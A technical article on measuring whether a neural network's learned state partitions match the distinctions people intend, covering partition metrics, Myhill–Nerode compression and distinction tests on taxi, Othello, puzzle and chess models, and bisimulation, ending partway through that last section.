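# Testing whether a model's internal world states match the distinctions humans intend

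## States, partitions and what counts as a match

A neural network trained to continue sequences of moves, words or directions learns to respond alike to some situations and differently to others, and so divides the world into states. People also divide the world into states, such as different board positions, different street corners, or whether a vault still holds its diamond. Automata theory, reinforcement learning and interpretability research (the study of how networks work internally) each supply tests of whether the two divisions agree. These tests do not all use the same definition of agreement, so it helps to define a match before running any of them.

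A goal, a rule or a monitor stated in human terms works only if the model keeps the distinctions that those terms draw. Suppose an alarm should sound when the diamond leaves the vault. If the model treats "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" as the same state, no alarm that relies on the model's states will go off when a thief tapes a photograph over the lens. (Finding the human concept among the system's own categories is the problem that Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes, also with diamonds.)

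A model can perform well even when its internal states don't match the distinctions humans intend. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs looked little like Manhattan, and the networks' route planning broke down when the researchers added detours.

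Training for prediction does not guarantee a match either. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. It adds that such a model needs to represent only what is sufficient for useful prediction and control. The distinctions that are sufficient for the training task may be coarser or finer than the human ones, or may divide situations along different lines.

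### Five positions on a line

A very small world can show most of the difficulties. A walker stands on one of five positions in a row, numbered 1 to 5. It can move left, stay, or move right, and stepping off either end is illegal. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran learning experiments on such lines with two to five positions.

A *history* is the sequence of moves so far, and a *continuation* is a sequence that may follow it. Suppose the walker starts at position 1. The histories "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both bring it to position 3, so the same continuations are legal after each. A *state* is everything about a situation that matters for what can happen next, so the walker's state is just its position, regardless of the route it took. A *partition* divides all situations or histories into non-overlapping groups, called blocks, and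 each block counts as one state. For example, the walker has five legal histories of length two. The partition by position sorts them into three blocks, with two histories ending at position 1, two at position 2 and one at position 3. The *intended partition* is the division that people want the model to use, and for the walker we take it to be the division into five positions.

Researchers mostly describe such worlds in one of two ways. A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states in which each input symbol leads from a state to exactly one next state. Since every symbol has to lead somewhere, the walker's DFA needs a sixth state, called "reject", which the walker enters by stepping off the end and can never leave. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of acting in a world, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The line becomes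 an MDP if position 5 has a reward and "right" fails one time in ten. The DFA specifies only which moves are legal, while the MDP also specifies how likely each outcome is and what reward it brings.

A model might track only which moves are legal next. The legal moves are stay and right at position 1, left and stay at position 5, and all three at positions 2, 3 and 4. The blocks {1}, {2,3,4} and {5} therefore form the *next-token partition*, which groups all states that have the same legal next symbols. The five-position partition *refines* this one, meaning that it only splits its blocks further, and the three-block partition is a *coarsening* of the five-position one. The two partitions are identical on a line of two or three positions and first differ on a line of four.

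The three blocks determine which moves are legal now, but not which will be legal one step later, because a walker somewhere in {2,3,4} that steps left may land on 1 or remain in the block. Longer continuations can distinguish positions within the block. For example, "left, left" is legal from position 3 but illegal from position 2.

### How far apart are the two partitions?

A *wrong merge* occurs when the model treats two situations as one state although the intended partition separates them. A *wrong split* occurs when the model treats two situations as different states although the intended partition joins them. Compared with the five positions, the next-token partition contains only wrong merges. Five positions make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The block {2,3,4} wrongly joins three of them (2 with 3, 2 with 4, and 3 with 4), and the other seven are correct.

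The Rand index turns this count of disagreeing pairs into a score. *Comparing Clusterings* (Meilă, 2005) gives the formula as (n(n−1) − 2D) / n(n−1), for n items with D disagreeing pairs. Here n = 5 and D = 3, so the score is (20 − 6) / 20 = 0.7. Identical partitions would score 1.

A different measure counts bits. Meilă introduced the *variation of information* in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information* as the amount of information lost and gained in changing from one partition to the other. For partitions C and C′ it is

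H(C) + H(C′) − 2I(C, C′),

where H is the entropy of a partition, the average number of bits needed to name the block that a randomly drawn item falls in, and I is the information that the two partitions share. If the five positions are equally likely, the calculation goes as follows.

- The five-position partition has entropy log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.
- The three-block partition has entropy 2 × (1/5) × log₂ 5 + (3/5) × log₂ (5/3) ≈ 0.93 + 0.44 = 1.37 bits.
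- The position fixes the block, so the shared information is all of the 1.37 bits.
- The variation of information is 2.32 + 1.37 − 2 × 1.37 ≈ 0.95 bits.

The 0.95 missing bits come from the middle block. The walker is there three fifths of the time, and the model's state then leaves three equally likely candidates, so log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits are missing. Three fifths of 1.58 is 0.95.

The loss depends on the assumption that the positions are equally likely. A walker that picks at random among its legal moves is in the middle more often, because the inner positions have three legal moves and the ends have only two. In the long run it spends 9/13 of its time at positions 2, 3 and 4, which raises the loss to about 1.10 bits even though the partitions are the same.

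Measures that count pairs and measures that count bits can also disagree badly in bigger worlds. If a model confuses each of a hundred positions with one neighbour (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), only 50 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, so the Rand index is 0.99. Yet the model's state never identifies the exact position and always loses exactly one bit. Meilă notes this kind of behaviour in the Rand index as the number of clusters grows. She also proves, roughly, that no sensible distance between partitions can add up along successive splits and merges, add up block by block in proportion to size, and stay below a fixed ceiling. The variation of information has the first two properties but no fixed ceiling. A single "percentage of match" for a model's states is therefore somewhat suspect until one knows which measure produced it.

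### Three standards of match

The strictest standard is identity, which requires the model's blocks to be exactly the intended blocks. The blocks' labels do not matter, so a model that numbers the positions from right to left still has the same partition.

Under the weaker standard of refinement, the model may split intended blocks but may not merge them. For example, a model that tracks both position and last move treats "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" as different states, although both end at position 3. This model fails the identity standard but meets refinement, because pooling its blocks for each position recovers the intended ones.

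However, refinement is easy to achieve, because a lookup table that gives every history its own block refines every partition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a program could use such a table to predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, and that it seems unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game. Their definition therefore requires a *simple* function, such as a linear one, from the network's internal state to the state of the world. Without some condition of this sort, a system that had only memorised its histories would pass a test for refinement.

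The third standard concerns one concept at a time, and a concept passes if it is a union of model blocks. This is often all that a rule needs. "Stop when you are at an end" depends only on the set {1,5}, which is the union of {1} and {5}, so a model with the next-token blocks {1}, {2,3,4} and {5} can follow it without distinguishing position 2 from 3. The same model cannot express "left of centre", the set {1,2}, because position 2 shares a block with 3 and 4. Even with more training data, the best rule built on these blocks would answer "no" for the whole middle block and be wrong at position 2, which is one time in five if positions are equally likely.

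Rough set theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with concepts too fine for the available information, has terms for this. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rudiments of rough sets*, call a set definable if it is a union of blocks. Any other set has a lower approximation, the items that certainly belong to it, and an upper approximation, the items that possibly do. For "left of centre" these are {1} and {1,2,3,4}. They differ by the block {2,3,4}, where the three-block model does not determine whether an item is left of centre. *An Error Detection and Correction Framework for Connectomics* (2017), which deals with tracing neurons in brain images, provides a way to measure this failure. It gives each true object a merge score, which is zero exactly when the object is a union of proposed blocks. "At an end" scores 0, and "left of centre" scores half of log₂ 3, about 0.79 bits.

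If every block of the intended partition is a union of model blocks, then the model's partition refines the intended one. Passing a test for one concept does not guarantee that the model's states match the other intended distinctions. Li and colleagues' example of a world model in a real network is a single neuron whose activation follows the sentiment of an Amazon review. Other researchers had trained the network to predict the next character of such reviews. The neuron could track sentiment perfectly even if the network failed to distinguish most other things a reader would want to know about the review.

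### Why one score is not enough

The table holds the three-block model fixed and changes what people intend, again with equally likely positions.

| Intended partition | Wrong merges (of 10 pairs) | Wrong splits (of 10 pairs) | Rand index | Bits lost by merging | Bits added by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every position separate | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Left {1,2}, centre {3}, right {4,5} | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
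| At an end {1,5}, in between {2,3,4} | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 |

The two columns of bits add up to the variation of information. One reason to keep them separate is that either error alone is easy to avoid. A model can avoid all wrong splits by putting every history in one block, or all wrong merges by giving each history its own block. Vafa, Chang and colleagues compare their own pair of scores to precision and recall because a model that gives the same answer to everything does perfectly on one score and terribly on the other. In *V-Measure*, Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) make the same distinction for data clusters, calling the two properties homogeneity (no wrong merges) and completeness (no wrong splits).

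Wrong merges and wrong splits also cause different problems. A wrong merge removes a distinction, and nothing that works only from the merged state can recover it. A wrong split keeps that distinction but adds an unnecessary one, which can prevent the model from applying what it learns about one state to the other. For example, a navigation network might represent the same street corner as different states depending on the route the taxi took there. If the corner closes, the network might learn this only for taxis arriving from the north and keep sending taxis from the south through it.

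People who map neurons ran into this problem long ago. *A Context-aware Delayed Agglomeration Framework for Electron Microscopy Segmentation* (2014) reports false merges and false splits separately because false merges do more harm. In *Learning and Segmenting Dense Voxel Embeddings for 3D Neuron Reconstruction* (2019), a step that rejoined broken fragments cut the split part of the variation of information from 0.1025 to 0.0276, while the merge part rose from 0.0163 to 0.0194. The sum alone would show a large improvement and hide the slight increase in merge error, which arose because the step correctly joined a fragment that already contained a small merge error. For a safety monitor, I expect merge errors to matter most, since they are the ones that cause missed alarms.

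### The partition in behaviour and the partition in activations

So far the model's blocks were given, but a real network's blocks have to be found from its behaviour or from its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The partition shown in behaviour puts two histories in the same block when the network's outputs after them agree. The partition held in activations does so when the activations agree, or differ only in ways that a chosen readout ignores. The definition needs a readout because different histories hardly ever produce exactly the same activations, so without one almost every network would have one block per history.

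A network computes its outputs from its activations, so every distinction in its behaviour must exist somewhere in those activations, but a distinction in the activations need not affect behaviour. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games and read the board from their activations with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's internal numbers. In most of the networks, the board that the probe read had no causal role in predicting the next move. In one experiment, the networks played against an opponent that always chose the legal move that made the probe's reading as wrong as possible. In all twelve networks trained on random games, this opponent provoked illegal replies less often than one that moved at random (89% against 95% for the ordinary next-token network with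 the smallest dataset). If those networks used that board to choose their moves, we would expect this opponent to provoke illegal replies more often than the random one.

Researchers disagree about which partition to call a world model. Li and colleagues define a world model by the system's internals, partly because the heated disputes in the field are about how systems work and whether their accuracy will carry over to new situations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues object that if a probe could read several partitions from the same activations, it cannot show which one the network uses.

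For chess and the Manhattan street map, which has 4,580 intersections, people know the intended partition exactly and can compare either version of the model's partition with it. They have no exact partition for most human concepts. Pawlak and Skowron consider almost all concepts in natural language vague, and Li and colleagues give "is socially toxic" as an example of a term that people understand but can hardly formalise.

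## The Myhill–Nerode test: grouping histories by what can follow

When all that matters is which sequences are valid, automata theory gives an exact rule for grouping histories into states. Two histories belong in the same state, and are called *Myhill–Nerode equivalent*, if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. The rule uses only valid continuations, not positions, boards or street corners, so researchers can apply it to both the world and a network's outputs and compare the two groupings without examining the network's internals.

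### The theorem

The logicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode published the theorem in the late 1950s. It concerns a set of valid sequences, which automata theory calls a language. Some DFA recognises the language if and only if equivalence sorts all histories into finitely many classes. The smallest such DFA then has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states.

A DFA's current state determines which continuations are valid. Two histories that lead to the same state therefore have the same valid continuations and are equivalent, so a DFA with n states has at most n classes.

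Conversely, suppose there are finitely many classes. We can build a DFA by making each class a state and letting the symbol *a* lead from the class of a history *s* to the class of *sa*, which is *s* followed by *a*. This transition is well defined because it doesn't depend on which history we pick from the class. If *s* and *t* are equivalent, then so are *sa* and *ta*, because following *sa* with *x* gives the same string as following *s* with *ax*, and the same holds for *t*.

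The minimal DFA is unique for the same reasons. In any DFA for the language, histories from different classes must end in different states. A DFA with no more states than classes therefore has exactly one state for each class. This also fixes its transitions, since *a* must lead from the state for the class of *s* to the state for the class of *sa*.

The five-position line has six classes, one for each position and one for all histories that have stepped off the end. As before, "left, left" separates position 2 from 3. "Right, right" separates 3 from 4, and either continuation separates 2 from 4. A single move separates each end from every other position. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3, so no continuation separates them. The intended partition into five positions is therefore also the Myhill–Nerode partition, and no smaller machine accepts exactly the walker's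 legal sequences.

### How long a continuation it takes

Two states may look alike for many steps before a continuation separates them. In a minimal automaton with n states, the shortest separating continuation can be up to n − 2 symbols long. We can derive this bound by grouping together states that no continuation of up to k symbols can separate. For k = 0 there are two groups, the valid states and the invalid ones. Each time k grows by one, at least one group splits, until a round in which none does, and after that no group ever splits again. So as long as every round has split a group, there are at least k + 2 groups after k rounds. Since n states can form at most n groups, the splitting must be over by k = n − 2.

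In some automata, the shortest sequence that separates two states is as long as the bound allows. Suppose the walker starts at position 5 and can only move left. Four steps to the left are legal from position 5 but not from position 4, and no shorter sequence separates the two. This machine has six states, counting "reject", so the bound is 6 − 2 = 4. On the ordinary two-way line, two moves are enough because one end is always close.

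A next-symbol test checks only the first step of such a continuation. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole language if it allows exactly the legal next symbols after every history. But they use a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can be almost perfect at this and still have recovered almost nothing. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column still has room.

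Suppose a model ignores the board and always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, it has 1,001 possible counts, only one of which is "full". No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3% of states, so every move the model predicts in those states is legal. Yet the model treats all boards as one state, which is the largest wrong merge possible.

Testing somewhat longer continuations at random does not help much either. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two boards that a four-move continuation can separate, but many other continuations, some as long as 29 moves, are legal on both boards and so do not separate them.

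### Scoring a model where two states come apart

Vafa and colleagues therefore ignore the *interior*, the set of continuations valid from both states being compared. The *boundary* consists of the continuations that are valid from the first state and become invalid from the second only at their last symbol. For positions 3 and 2, "left" lies in the interior, while "left, left" and "left, stay, left" lie on the boundary. "Left, left, stay" is not on the boundary, because a walker starting at position 2 steps off the line on the second move, before the last symbol.

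A model has a boundary too. For two histories, it consists of the continuations that the model accepts after the first and, only at the last symbol, rejects after the second. Let B be the true boundary and D the set of all continuations valid from the first state only, and let Bₘ and Dₘ be the model's versions of these sets. The two basic measures are

boundary recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B|  and  boundary precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|.

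Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model also treats as separating the two histories. Precision is the share of continuations the model treats as separating that truly separate them. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts every continuation after every history, so its recall is 0 for any two different boards, however much their legal continuations overlap.

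The *compression score* uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so precision is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over many pairs, and it is lower when the model wrongly distinguishes more of them. For example, "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3, so a model that accepts "left, left" after the first but not the second scores 0 on that pair.

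The *distinction scores* measure precision and recall on histories that lead to different states. Low recall suggests that the model wrongly merges states. Low precision means that the model separates the states by continuations that do not separate them.

A trained network gives every symbol at least a tiny probability, so the test also needs a threshold for acceptance. Vafa and colleagues count a symbol as accepted if its probability is above 0.01, and a continuation as accepted if all its symbols are.

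### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment used records of New York taxi rides from 2014. Each training sequence listed an origin, a destination, a series of turns, each in one of eight compass directions, and an end marker. A ride may end only at its destination, so a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. With 4,580 intersections, there are about 21 million states.

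Vafa and colleagues built three sets of training data: shortest routes, shortest routes under randomly simulated traffic, and random walks through the streets. They trained a network with 89 million parameters on the first set and a network with 1.5 billion parameters on each of the other two.

No one can list every continuation that such a network accepts, so the researchers sampled. To test compression, they drew 30 complete continuations from the network after one history and checked each turn of those continuations after the other history. The pair failed if any turn fell below the threshold. To test distinction, they drew 1,000 pairs of states and worked out the true boundary for continuations of five turns. They also trained a probe to read the current intersection from the network's last layer.

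| Training data | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network scored almost perfectly on the next-turn test, the probe test and both distinction tests, but in half of the compression tests it accepted a continuation after one history and rejected it after an equivalent one. When Vafa and colleagues limited the continuations to a single turn, the same network scored 100% on compression, so its errors appear only in longer continuations.

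The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the true intersections and followed 6,400 routes that the network produced between random points. Where a route took a turn that does not exist, their algorithm added a new street, choosing the one that let the route continue for longest. The map for the random-walk network included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could only exist as flyovers. As a control, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the network's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to Manhattan's real street map, so isolated errors do not seem to explain the network's map.

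Detours generally hurt the networks with worse scores more. The shortest-route network produced a valid route 99% of the time without detours. This fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network still produced a valid route 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns with random legal ones, and 51% of the time when the replacements were the legal turns it had ranked lowest.

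### Othello and seating puzzles

The same contrast between training data appears in two networks that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Vafa and colleagues found that the championship network had a compression score of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while the synthetic-game network scored 0.98 and 1.00. Earlier tests of next moves and probes had shown little difference between the two. But when random detours replaced a tenth of each network's moves, the championship network completed only 5% of games legally, against 97% for the synthetic-game network.

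The third experiment tested eight general language models on logic puzzles with three people and three seats. A state here is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The highest compression score in the results table is 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, although according to the paper's text no model exceeded 40%.

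The researchers had no access to these models' token probabilities, so they described the same state in two ways and asked the model, for each description, whether a further statement was possible. This avoids the 0.01 threshold but leaves the score sensitive to random errors. The researchers tried five further statements per state and counted any conflicting pair of answers as a failure. Suppose a model tracks the state but gets each answer wrong 16% of the time, independently. Two answers then conflict about 27% of the time, so all five pairs agree with probability 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21, which is GPT-4's score. The experiment shows that GPT-4's judgements were inconsistent, but the cause could be random errors rather than a wrong partition.

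### What a low compression score shows

The taxi scores are harsh for the same reason. If the 30 continuations average 40 turns, each pair has to pass 1,200 checks. If the checks were independent, a network that was inconsistent on about one turn in 1,700 would fail half the pairs. So a score of 0.50 does not mean that the network misidentifies half of all intersections.

It also depends heavily on the threshold. The next table gives the random-walk network's scores from a separate set of runs, in which the score at the usual threshold was 0.46 rather than 0.50.

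| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network's world model is incoherent at every threshold, and no threshold gives perfect results. But the results at 0.0001 look considerably better than the headline figure, so a compression score means little without its threshold.

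#### Illegal or merely unlikely?

A threshold on probabilities also can't separate illegal moves from legal moves that rarely occur. On a shortest route, a driver almost never turns away from the destination, so the best possible predictor of such routes would give a legal turn in the wrong direction a probability near zero, as it would a turn into a wall. Low distinction recall is then partly due to the training data, whatever the network has learned about the streets.

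Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, provide evidence that this happens in practice. They trained a language model to write plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages. At a random step in each test plan, they checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. Models trained on random walks did so in about 80% of plans. For models trained on optimal plans, the figure was 9% for blocks and 4% for packages, although these models wrote valid plans almost every time. Yet simple probes could tell valid from invalid actions almost perfectly from the activations of both kinds of model. The information was there, but the probabilities did not reflect it. (The researchers did not test whether the models used it.)

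A good legality score did not guarantee better planning either. When Emami and colleagues increased the number of blocks from at most five to six, the random-walk models reached none of the goals, while the models trained on optimal plans reached 59%.

This objection is weaker against the random-walk taxi network, because random walks take every legal turn fairly often. Other evidence also suggests that the shortest-route network lacks a good map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the taxi networks and could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-route network, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk network.

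#### Losing the place on a correct map

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk network has a largely correct map of Manhattan but sometimes loses track of its position. They examined 146 pairs of equivalent histories, 94 of which failed the compression test. In all 146 pairs, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activations at the end of both histories. The 94 failures arose later, while the network followed the continuation.

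They then kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the correct intersection remained readable after both histories in 99.8% of cases. I find this the most convincing part of their argument, because a wrong split at the end of the histories should not depend so strongly on the distance to the destination. Most failures occurred in conditions that were rare in training, such as being many turns into a ride and still far from the destination. When the researchers strengthened the network's signal for the correct intersection after every turn, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

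The compression score is still correct as a description of behaviour. If a network accepts a route after one history and rejects the same route after an equivalent history, its outputs distinguish two histories that the street map treats as the same state, and a passenger would notice. But the score cannot identify the cause, because it is low both when a network has a wrong map and when it follows a correct map unreliably. These two problems need different repairs.

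Comparing activations at the moment the histories end is one way to remove the long continuation from the score. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a study of networks that write out intermediate steps, defines compression for two prompts that lead to the same state as the number of neurons active on both, divided by the number active on either. But neurons that are active together need not have the same effect on what follows, so this score lacks the link to continuations that made the original one a Myhill–Nerode test.

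#### Which pairs enter the average

High distinction scores can also be misleading. Manhattan's map has 9,846 street segments and about 10.5 million pairs of intersections, so fewer than one random pair in a thousand consists of neighbouring corners. We should expect about one such pair among the 1,000 that Vafa and colleagues sampled. A recall of 1.00 shows that the network can tell apart places that are mostly far from each other. A network that confused every corner with the next one along could score almost as well, much like the hundred-position model with a Rand index of 0.99. Reporting recall separately for pairs that are close together or have the same legal turns would be more informative.

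Sampling also misses rare failures, which researchers can look for directly by having an opponent search for moves that provoke illegal replies.

### Training networks to merge equivalent histories

Next-token training does little to make a transformer treat equivalent histories alike. The network can look back at every earlier symbol whenever it makes a prediction, so it never has to compress the past into a single state. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a second training task. A small extra network receives the transformer's current hidden state (its final-layer activations) and the next symbol, and is trained to predict the next hidden state. This pushes the transformer towards hidden states that can be updated one symbol at a time, as in an automaton.

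The researchers trained on the random-walk taxi data for six passes, where Vafa and colleagues had used one.

| Network | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Predicting several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next-latent prediction | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The new task raised compression by a modest 0.06. The increase from 0.50 in the original study to 0.65 here is larger and came without any change of task. Longer training may therefore matter more, although the two groups' networks and procedures may also differ in other ways. Predicting several tokens ahead improved performance on detours as much as the new task did, but didn't raise compression. Beckmann and colleagues later compared two smaller networks of equal size and found a similarly small difference, 0.556 with next-latent prediction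 and 0.523 without.

Teoh and colleagues also prove that if a network performs both tasks perfectly, its hidden state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. This rules out wrong merges but not wrong splits, because a hidden state that stored the entire history would also meet the condition. The theorem guarantees only a refinement of the Myhill–Nerode partition, so any merging of equivalent histories is an empirical result.

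### Chess positions and their continuations

Chess allows a more direct test, because a model can write out its prediction of the current position. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 real games, each cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and prompted it for the resulting position. Counting wrong squares can be a misleading way to score the answers, because a board that lacks only a king has more than 98% of its squares right but is not a possible chess position.

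The researchers instead compared which four-move continuations are legal from the predicted and true positions. Precision is the probability that a random legal continuation from the predicted position is also legal from the true one, and recall is the reverse. Precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. Over all games, ranking the answers this way agreed fairly well with ranking them by the number of text edits needed to correct them (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the agreement weakened as games got longer.

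Since the rules of chess determine what is legal in both positions, no probability threshold is involved, and an unlikely move counts the same as a popular one. But the score rewards the overlap that the boundary measures were designed to exclude. On the five-position line, a model that answers "2" when the walker is at 3 gets a nearly perfect score. Every two-move continuation from 2 is also legal from 3, so precision is 1. Of the nine equally likely two-move continuations from 3, only "left, left" is illegal from 2, so recall is 8/9. In cumulative Connect-4 with tall columns, almost any two boards would look identical at a depth of four moves.

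Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, went back to exact positions at a much larger scale. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 of its parts are right: the 64 squares, the side to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. The researchers compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, which carry a running state from move to move, at four sizes between about 3 and 43 million parameters.

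Each of the three test sets had 10,000 games. The first had new human games, the second had games in which both sides chose uniformly at random among their legal moves, and the third had random games of this kind cut to the lengths of the human ones. The figures are the percentage of positions that the largest networks got exactly right.

| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
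|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE (recurrent) | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 (recurrent) | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

All four networks look nearly perfect on human games. Their accuracy differs on random games, even those of the same length as human games, and they make many more errors on long random games. Mamba-3 tracked only 11% of the full-length random games correctly from beginning to end. Unfamiliar move symbols cannot explain the drop, since every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training data. Memorised positions do not explain the success on human games either, since accuracy stayed above 99.9% on positions that were absent from training. The networks had learned rules that work for the kinds of games people play but are less reliable on other games. Smaller networks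 differed more on human games. With about 3 million parameters, the transformer got 27% of positions right and Mamba-3 got 52%.

Some of the errors would not matter for a Myhill–Nerode test. One of the two counters gives the number of the current move, and two positions that differ only in this number have the same legal moves from then on. The benchmark's intended partition is finer than the Myhill–Nerode one in this respect. When Walker and Lyons left out both counters, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy on the full-length random games rose from 61% to 87%, and Mamba-3's from 81% to 92%. (The other counter tracks moves since the last capture or pawn move and does matter for some draws.)

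The benchmark also differs from the taxi study in that Walker and Lyons gave the networks the correct position after every move during training. Their results show how well these designs can learn the intended partition when given it, but not whether a network trained only to predict moves would learn it too.

### Newer language models

The language models in the seating puzzles date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from StateBench, a set of problems about variables in a long list of assignments. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces it. In the easiest problems, a variable keeps its first value. Harder problems assign it new values, still harder ones increment its current value, and the hardest swap values between variables.

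Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the first two kinds. On increments and swaps, they fell to chance level once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A single missed swap can change the final answer, whereas a fresh value makes everything before it irrelevant. These results show that current models can lose track of a fully specified state if the history is long enough and every step matters. They don't show whether a model merged two states or split one, because they measure only final answers.

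The same study includes what amounts to a small compression test. The researchers wrote each problem in six formats, such as program code or edits to a spreadsheet, without changing the underlying state. Some small models solved the easiest problems almost perfectly in one format but were near chance in another.

### The need for a known automaton

All of these tests require a way to determine which continuations are valid, and Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to known DFAs as the main limitation of their method. For "the diamond is still in the vault", nobody has a program that accepts exactly the sequences of events that are possible while the diamond is there. Under the theorem, two states also count as different even if only an extremely long continuation separates them, and an observer with limited time may never be able to use that difference.

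Even with a known automaton, validity may be the wrong property to preserve. If the two ends of the line are joined, so that a step right from position 5 leads to position 1, every move is legal everywhere. No continuation then separates any two positions, so the Myhill–Nerode partition has a single block. A model that merges all five positions would pass every test in this section, but if position 5 holds a reward, the model cannot be used to find it.

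## Bisimulation and state abstraction: which states may be merged

When the five positions form a ring, the Myhill–Nerode test cannot tell the position with the reward from the other four. Bisimulation can, because it compares rewards and probabilities. A *bisimulation* of an MDP is a partition in which any two states in the same block have the same reward for every action and the same chance of moving to each block under every action. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write the condition for two states s and s′ as

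r(s, a) = r(s′, a)  and  P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a)

for every action a and every block C, where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing anywhere in C.

The second equation concerns transitions into blocks, so two states can share a block even if they never lead to the same successor, as long as their successors share blocks too. An MDP can have several bisimulations. Giving each state its own block is always one of them, but it merges nothing. The *coarsest* bisimulation merges every pair of states that any bisimulation merges, and is usually the one worth comparing with a model's partition.

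### Running the refinement algorithm

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that finds the coarsest bisimulation. It starts from an initial partition of the states, which records the distinctions that must be kept, such as differences in reward. If the states in a block differ in their probability of moving to some block under some action, the algorithm splits their block so that the states in each part have the same probability. It repeats this until no block needs splitting. Two states that the algorithm separates cannot share a block in any bisimulation that respects the initial partition, so no split has to be undone and the order of the splits does not affect the result.

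On the line, the initial partition can be the next-token partition {1}, {2,3,4}, {5}, with "reject" in its own block. Only {2,3,4} has more than one member, so only that block can split.

| Position | "Left" leads to | "Stay" leads to | "Right" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1} | {2,3,4} | {2,3,4} |
| 3 | {2,3,4} | {2,3,4} | {2,3,4} |
| 4 | {2,3,4} | {2,3,4} | {5} |

All three rows differ, so the block splits into {2}, {3} and {4}. One round has separated all five positions, and blocks with a single state cannot split further. If "right" fails one time in ten, the last entry becomes "{5} with probability 0.9", and the rows still differ.

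This is the same procedure that gave the bound of n − 2 on separating continuations. For a deterministic machine whose only label is whether a sequence is valid, the coarsest bisimulation and the Myhill–Nerode partition are identical. They differ on the ring, where the reward gives the initial partition {5}, {1,2,3,4}. The first round separates 1 and 4, which are next to the reward, and the second separates 2 from 3.

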